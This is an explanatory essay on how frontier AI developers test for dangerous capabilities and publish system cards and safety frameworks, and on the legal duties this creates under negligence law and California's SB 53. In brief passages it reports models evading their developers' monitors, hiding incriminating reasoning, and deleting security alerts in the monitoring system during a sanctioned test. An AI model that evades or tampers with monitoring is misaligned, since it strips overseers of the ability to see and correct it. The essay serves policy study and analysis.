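# Published warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and the duties that follow from them

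## What AI labs publish before harm occurs

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities and publish many of the results. A test might measure how well a model can break into a computer system, or how much it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish such findings, along with plans for what they will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. Most of this practice dates from 2023 or later. When a company describes a danger in its own product, it gives other people a chance to prepare, but it also creates a dated record that it knew about the danger, which is legally awkward.

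### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or help someone else do it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine abilities worth testing for, including exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to build weapons and escaping from the computers that host the model. They distinguished these abilities from a model's propensity, or its tendency to use a harmful ability. But their rule of thumb was that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

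OpenAI's testing of its Astra model in the summer of 2026 is an example. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached it. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that call for attacks on known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on that set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened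 a single file. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, the measures that reduce the chance or size of harm, and released Astra on 3 September.

A result like this measures ability, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that evaluation results cannot express risk by themselves. It also warns that a test may not draw out everything a model can do, so a success is better evidence about ability than a failure. Astra found two new flaws, which proves that it can find them, but a model that finds none may just have been tested poorly.

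### Three kinds of document

Developers report most of these findings in system cards, which they publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including training data, internal use, refusals of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round those refusals. It also includes findings unwelcome to the company, such as that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Developers also revise cards after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI changed Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

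A threat profile sets out what harm a model could do, by what route and with what likelihood. Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report must cover the company's models, the specific ways they might pose threats and the safeguards in force, and give an overall level of risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three routes to catastrophe covered in the August 2026 report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The report expresses likelihoods in words. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the same report, it disclosed that the contractor chats had run without the filters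 for eleven months. No capability test would have revealed that gap, which is a good reason for a threat profile to cover safeguards as well as models.

The plan behind both documents is a safety framework, which describes how a developer will test its models and respond when tests show danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them used capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for a stated response, and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before a model's release, and a "Critical" one, which requires them during development too. This is why Astra's training was disrupted as well as its launch. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment, meaning that if a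 model reaches the threshold, then named safeguards will be in place or work will stop.

All these documents rely heavily on the developer's own word. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports but points out this weakness. Outside review can show how much this matters. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR saw both the published text and non-public material, and did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

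### How publication became the norm

The first big dispute over publishing dangerous AI work concerned GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible English prose. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company released only the smallest of its four versions, fearing that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the largest after nine months, leaving time between releases to study misuse. OpenAI gave four research institutions early access and watched online forums for signs of abuse. It found people discussing misuse but little sign that they had the skill or the plans to carry it out.

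OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. Critics used the same analogy against the company. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy, partly to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers usually wait only about a month before going public. Another student, in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

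In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought both sides of the debate over publishing AI research had borrowed too freely from computer security. Disclosing a software flaw tends to help defenders because the maker can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Some other dangers can't be fixed this way. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that much AI research was more like the master key case, and that openness would therefore do less for security in AI than in software.

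By 2023 attention had moved to publishing the results of tests on a model, which a developer can do without handing over the model. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report evaluation results and risk assessments to outsiders, and also to use testing to inform decisions about training, release and security. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December.

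The United Kingdom and South Korea then turned a practice of a few companies into an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to tell the public how they carried this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion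 to the public benefit. In those cases they would share more with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

### Where a duty could come from

A published warning about a dangerous AI capability raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether people are safe enough if the developer discloses the danger and does nothing more. The second is what the developer has to do next, such as adding safeguards, delaying a release or telling particular people. The third arises after harm, when a court or regulator must decide what the warning proves, and in whose favor. A developer might publish a thorough account of a danger and still owe further precautions, and both sides might later cite that account in court.

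A developer could have a duty to act because it created the danger, knew of it, or promised to respond to it, or because a statute requires it to act.

Suppose a company makes electric heaters, and its engineers find that the thermostat in one model can stick, so that the heater runs until something nearby catches fire. They report this only in an internal memo. The company still owes a duty of care to the people in its customers' homes, because it made and sold heaters that could burn them. If the duty began only with a public announcement, the company could escape it by keeping quiet. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or their property, and that a company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract.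 Before the memo, the company could argue that it had no reason to expect a fire, but shipping the same heater unchanged afterwards is much harder to defend.

Knowing about a danger matters less legally for someone who has no responsibility for it. A rival's engineer who takes the heater apart and notices the fault would ordinarily owe its buyers nothing, since the common law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. Knowledge changes how much care the law can reasonably require from whoever made or controls the dangerous thing. A company in that position may still be liable if it didn't know of the danger. For example, van der Merwe and colleagues find liability plausible when a developer releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and a criminal then uses it to build a destructive computer worm.

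Promises and statutes can add to the heater company's duties. If it promises to replace every faulty thermostat within a month, some owners will keep a heater they would have thrown out, and the company may be liable for a delay as well as for the fault. A statute can require the company to report the fault to a regulator even if it has promised nothing. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

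### Negligence and what publication adds

When someone is hurt, the usual claim is negligence. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was damage the law compensates. Even if a system card is alarming, there is no negligence claim without such damage.

When courts decide whether someone breached a duty of care, they consider what others in the trade do, but they can require more. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few other tugs had one, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost without one. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force, since a court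 can use them to judge what was reasonable. The case also implies that a developer's safeguards may be inadequate even if they match everyone else's.

Causation is likely to be the harder element to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen with a model's help may never learn that AI was involved. Courts also tend to find that misuse by a third party, such as the thief, breaks the chain between defendant and injury if the defendant could not have foreseen it. A published warning bears most directly on foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers' own acknowledgements of misuse to support a finding that the misuse was foreseeable. Anthropic, for example, judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone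 with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it would struggle afterwards to call that kind of misuse unforeseeable. An internal memo could prove the same knowledge, but a plaintiff would first have to obtain it. The argument has limits, because foreseeability is a flexible concept and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee.

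Publication also gives notice to third parties, but how much that helps depends on what they can do with it. A leaflet about a heater's thermostat helps an owner who reads it and unplugs the heater, but not a guest asleep in the next room. A better thermostat protects both. This difference between warning of a danger and removing it matters more for AI, because many of the people at risk never chose to use the model. OpenAI said it was disclosing the two new flaws Astra found to the maintainers of the software, who can fix them. A member of the public who learns that a model could help with a pathogen has no comparable step to take. Their safety depends on safeguards, which usually reduce a danger without removing it. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, so roughly one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. The company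 has further layers of protection behind those refusals.

Other people may also rely on what a developer publishes. A hospital might connect a model to its records because the system card describes monitoring that stops unauthorised actions, or a government might delay a rule because companies have promised to halt at a threshold. If the safeguard was missing, the statement itself did harm by leading people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. How far anyone could reasonably rely on a statement depends on how firm it was. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from industry-wide recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone, and it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". A plaintiff would have trouble showing reasonable reliance on a goal with that label, but much less with a flat promise that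 a named safeguard would be in place before release.

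## Claude Opus 4 and commitments made in advance

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model, because it could not rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. It was acting on an if-then commitment it had first published in September 2023. Nine months after the release, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made its promise to pause depend on what its competitors were doing.

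### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has a deployment standard for misuse by users and a security standard for theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Every Anthropic model before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves.

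Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, required ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had in mind someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, who had funding and up to a year to spend. It asked how much more that person could do with the model than with the online resources available in 2023. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

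Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons, since a pandemic could do the most damage, and ran no chemical tests of its own. Its system card for Opus 4 lists six kinds of biological test for this threshold. Some were no longer useful. For example, Anthropic's previous model had already beaten the human experts' average of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images. Two long tasks on acquiring a virus were more informative. Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would suggest a model was under the threshold and a score above 80% would suggest it was over. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They saw substantially more risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, but also errors by the model that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

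The test closest to the wording of the threshold was an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic hired outside participants, divided them into groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

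| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was just inside the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical mistake. But an average score of 70% instead of 63% would have reached the 2.8 threshold, and seven points is a small margin with so few participants and such a wide spread of scores.

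The upper line, a fivefold uplift, was less useful because no model could have reached it. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the gap between the two averages, which could be at most 0.75. The trial could give Anthropic reason for reassurance or concern, but it could hardly have proved that a model was over the threshold.

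It is also unclear how well a written plan predicts what someone could do in a laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) took up that question three weeks after the release, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Anthropic had already conceded in the system card that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world. People with good plans may still fail because they lack hands-on skill or materials, in which case the trial overstated the danger. But the trial may also have understated it, because participants had two days and the threshold allows for a year. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies from that July, lists one such trial at Anthropic and none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu.

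### Acting on an unclear result

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, and that this takes longer as models get closer to the threshold. The company did not claim that Opus 4 had crossed it. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give the next one the stronger safeguards anyway, because it wanted them running before they were necessary and expected the first version to need debugging.

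Anthropic called applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 a precautionary step, which slightly understates the requirement in its own policy. The policy required ASL-3 once the company could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the shorter public announcement, acknowledges that requirement and reserves the right to remove the safeguards if later tests put the model below the threshold.

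The rule makes sense because leaving out necessary safeguards is much worse than adding unnecessary ones. Unnecessary safeguards on Opus 4 would use some computing power and block some legitimate biology questions. But if Anthropic left out safeguards that the model needed, it might not find out until someone had used the model to make a weapon.

### The safeguards

The most important deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many questions. Someone building a weapon would need help with a long series of steps, so Anthropic worried much less about jailbreaks that extract a single fact. Slower monitoring systems looked for anything the classifiers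 had missed. The company also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and planned to retrain its classifiers within days or weeks of finding a new one. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions.

To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval, and access expired after a limited time. Company computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. With that limit, a thief would need a long time to copy out such large files, which would give the company a better chance of noticing.

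These measures were narrower than the threshold that triggered them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, and the security standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which a jailbreak could give them more easily than a theft could. It also failed to keep the filters on everywhere, as the eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats later showed.

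### The case for deciding early

The main argument for if-then commitments is that a company should decide how to respond to a worrying test result before it gets one. If it waits, it will be choosing when it has a finished model, customers expecting it and rivals about to release their own, all of which give it reasons to read the result leniently. If it picks the threshold and the response a year or two earlier, it has no particular launch to protect, and outsiders can later compare what it did with what it wrote.

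An early commitment also gets work started on security controls and classifiers, which take a long time to build and compete for staff with products that earn money. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes public goals as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with the company's immediate commercial priorities, and lists this among the successes of its earlier policy. If-then commitments may also be easier to agree on than a general slowdown. Two people who disagree about whether AI will help amateurs make weapons by next year can still agree on what a company should do if it does.

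The Opus 4 release is good evidence for the argument about preparation, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready and could release the model on the same day that it tightened its protections. For the same reason, it is weak evidence that a company would keep the more demanding part of such a commitment, which is to stop work when safeguards are not ready. The release also exposed a weakness in if-then commitments, which depend on tests that can show whether the condition has been met. Six kinds of test did not settle that question for Opus 4. The commitment worked because Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do if it couldn't tell.

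### How the promise to pause changed

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.0, which replaced that text in October 2024, gave the company more room for judgment. It could now argue that a model was safely below a threshold instead of running tests fixed in advance. Anthropic also acknowledged shortfalls in the policy's first year. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and the new version extended the deadline to six months. The lapse was trivial, and the company had a decent reason for the change, since rushing makes tests worse. But it had loosened a rule after breaking it, and nobody outside the company was in a position to object.

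Anthropic made two smaller revisions in the months before Opus 4. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, about a week before the release, it widened the group of insiders its security standard did not have to stop. A post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared as news of the release broke. "Quietly" is a little unfair, because Anthropic recorded both changes in a public changelog, but both did reduce what it had to do.

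The promise to pause remained after these revisions. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that if it was training a model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, and that security was not in place, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". If Anthropic could not protect a model it already had, even with temporary measures, it would delete the weights.

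Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite of the policy. Version 3.4 has been in force since July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. Where the old policy had "we will pause", version 3.4 has "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic now writes of its safety recommendations for the whole industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

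It gives competition as the reason. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could fully replace its research scientists and engineers or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make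 such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, which is the case people worry about most, Anthropic has promised only to consider a pause.

Some protections against future models also changed from promises to recommendations. For any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, version 2.2 required at least enough security to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Version 3.4 lists security of roughly that strength among its recommendations for the industry. For such models, Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and other measures that it expects to manage alone. The company still makes a firm commitment to maintain or improve the Opus 4 safeguards, whatever its rivals do. It has also met some of its softer goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier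 Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October 2026, nearly three months early.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, found in 2026 that several of them had weakened promises of this kind, citing, among other reasons, rivals who would not stop. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind had warned two months earlier that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. Each company can use the others' conduct to justify weakening its promises, and a regulator could stop this more easily than any of the companies could.

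In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it may pause even when it has no duty to, and on 30 November it chose to delay a release. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay in January. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), the delay applies to the general release of new advanced models, whereas the old promise had also covered training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argued that the industry had to slow down. He added that Anthropic would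 stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This counts against the view that investors will always punish caution, although six weeks is a short time and investors might have reacted very differently to a longer halt.

### Whether a promise that its author can rewrite still binds

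Anthropic can release itself from the commitments in its policy, whereas an ordinary promise can usually be waived only by the person it was made to. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. A sceptic could call the whole policy illusory, the term contract lawyers use for a promise that its maker stays free not to perform. California requires developers to comply with their published frameworks, but this helps only partly, since the company still writes the framework.

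I think most readers of the policy would agree that the sceptic goes too far, because an amendable rule still applies until someone amends it.

If Anthropic had kept training in 2025 without the required security, it would have publicly broken its promise. To avoid that, it would have needed a board vote, a new document and an explanation. These deterrents are real, but they stay about the same size, while a pause becomes more expensive as the model becomes more valuable. The promise is therefore weakest when a pause would be most expensive, which is the situation it was written for.

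Whether a developer is justified in rewriting a commitment depends largely on its reason for doing so. Anthropic sensibly says it will try not to make a goal in its safety roadmap less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it. Under that standard, better knowledge about testing would justify a revision. Competition is harder to count as new knowledge, because Anthropic already had rivals when it promised to pause. A promise to pause is also worth little if it holds only when nobody is competing.

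Anthropic's best reply is that keeping the promise could hurt the people it was supposed to protect. If pausing alone would put the least careful developer in the lead, the company should not pause just to be consistent. But there is little evidence for that prediction, since no leading developer has tried a long pause alone. Version 2.2 also had a narrower answer in a footnote, where Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. That exception dealt with the careless rival and kept the duty to pause in all other cases, whereas the 2026 rewrite made restraint the exception.

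Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, which it cannot edit, so changing its own policy does not release it from what it told governments. The commitments include a pledge to halt that has no exception for competitors. Each company sets its own thresholds, though, so Anthropic has some room to argue that its policy is compatible with the commitments.

The people who relied on the old promise are in very different positions. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down. Someone who took a job partly because of the pause commitment has a fair complaint, but can argue from inside the company or leave. An official who put off drafting a rule can start now. Most of the public has no such option and probably never read the policy.

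At a minimum, Anthropic owes the first two groups honest reasons and enough warning to change their plans. It owes the public some protection to replace the one it withdrew, but the new policy offers mostly information. Anthropic will disclose when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and the Trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on the dangers other companies' models already pose. The policy also now provides slightly less warning of changes. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a change before it took effect, while version 3.4 lets Anthropic publish it on the day it takes effect.

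## GPT-5.3-Codex and the laws on safety frameworks

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. Until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January, the worst consequence for OpenAI would have been bad publicity. The law lets the state's Attorney General seek penalties from a large developer that does not follow its published framework.

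### The rating and the disputed sentence

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI launched with a High rating for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three tests that serve as warning signs. The model matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and scored 90% at exploiting flaws in web applications, up from 87%. It also completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on whole networks, up from 8, which was the largest gain of the three.

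GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests. OpenAI rated it High because it could not rule that level out, the same precaution Anthropic had taken with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did not think the results proved the model was High, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and stop an attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security and protections against misuse by customers for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had both in place at launch, including automated monitors and identity checks for users who often made high-risk requests. But the framework also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These address the risk that a model works against its own developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can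 do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have these safeguards.

In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

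### Which reading fits the text

The phrase "in conjunction with", which supports OpenAI's reading, has been in the table since April 2025, so OpenAI did not invent that reading after the fact. The phrase appears in the column on risks, where OpenAI says that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could, if it also had long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards against misalignment are clearly a response to that danger, and the heading above them describes them as "risk-specific". On this view, a model without long-range autonomy does not create the risk and does not need the safeguards.

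But the safeguards column contains no such condition. OpenAI did limit the requirement to large-scale internal use, so it could have written this condition in too. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model has High capabilities in any tracked area. If the cyber requirement also depends on autonomy, it largely repeats that entry. Lawyers usually prefer a reading in which each provision adds something. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that after reading the documents "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

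The Midas Project reads the sentence more accurately, although OpenAI better explains why the safeguard exists. Because outsiders are supposed to rely on the document, its wording should probably count for more than the safeguard's purpose. A reader in 2025 who looked up what OpenAI would do about a model with High cyber capability would have found a plain requirement and could hardly have guessed that it depended on a phrase in the next column.

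The requirement also applies to internal use, which news coverage of the launch tended to obscure. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI needed the safeguards as soon as its staff began using the model on a large scale, even if it never sold access.

There is much less dispute about whether OpenAI would have met the requirement, had it applied. The company had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for about five months, but it reviewed their activity after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring "does not protect against harm or prevent the subversion of other safeguards" well enough for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the promise included the autonomy condition and whether the model met it.

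### The proxy tests

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or set threshold for long-range autonomy. It relied on the judgment of internal experts and on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project objected that this evidence could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

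Some outside evidence supports OpenAI. The security company Irregular tested the model on scenarios that require planning and adapting an attack over many stages. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model finished none of them, and that it kept losing track of the attack between stages or failing to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. A model with those weaknesses would struggle to run a long attack by itself.

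Other evidence in the system card is less comforting. The US government's AI testing centre found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model set off alerts that would have stopped it, then used a key it found in a log file to get into the security monitoring system and delete them. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar things again and failed. The disputed row of the table is about this ability to get past monitoring. The episode is not evidence that the model was acting against instructions, because OpenAI had told it to attack that network. OpenAI thought the results across these scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

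The two sets of results don't settle the matter, and OpenAI's handling of that uncertainty is the most questionable part of its defence. It could not tell whether the model had High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards for that level. It could not measure autonomy properly either, but it treated the lack of evidence as grounds for leaving off the safeguards that depended on autonomy. OpenAI can reply that its framework classed autonomy as a research category, meaning an area it was still learning to measure. That explains the difference, but it is also a reason not to make an important safeguard depend on autonomy. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework had no rule for what to do if the company couldn't tell whether the autonomy condition was met.

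### What the Attorney General did

When Nolan asked the California Attorney General's office about the accusation, a representative said the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's public actions since then have concerned other events. In August 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into a July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

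California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The suit also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, the same accusation made in February. But the Codex dispute has not produced a public ruling on what a developer must do under its framework, so other companies still do not know how strictly the state will interpret theirs.

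### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its most demanding duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks, using outside evaluators, protecting model weights and managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

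The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to do this in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

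Whenever a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Large developers must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took to follow their frameworks. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. Separate provisions protect employees who report serious dangers.

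SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A person injured by a model can't collect damages under the act.

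### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

In April 2025 OpenAI could choose which safeguards to include in its framework. From January 2026 the law required it to comply with whatever framework it published. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it also had to report on its risk assessments and the steps it had taken. The system card gave the High rating and described the limits of the internal monitoring, so anyone could check it against the framework for gaps, as The Midas Project did within days. The Attorney General could then have sued, and a court would have had to decide what the framework required.

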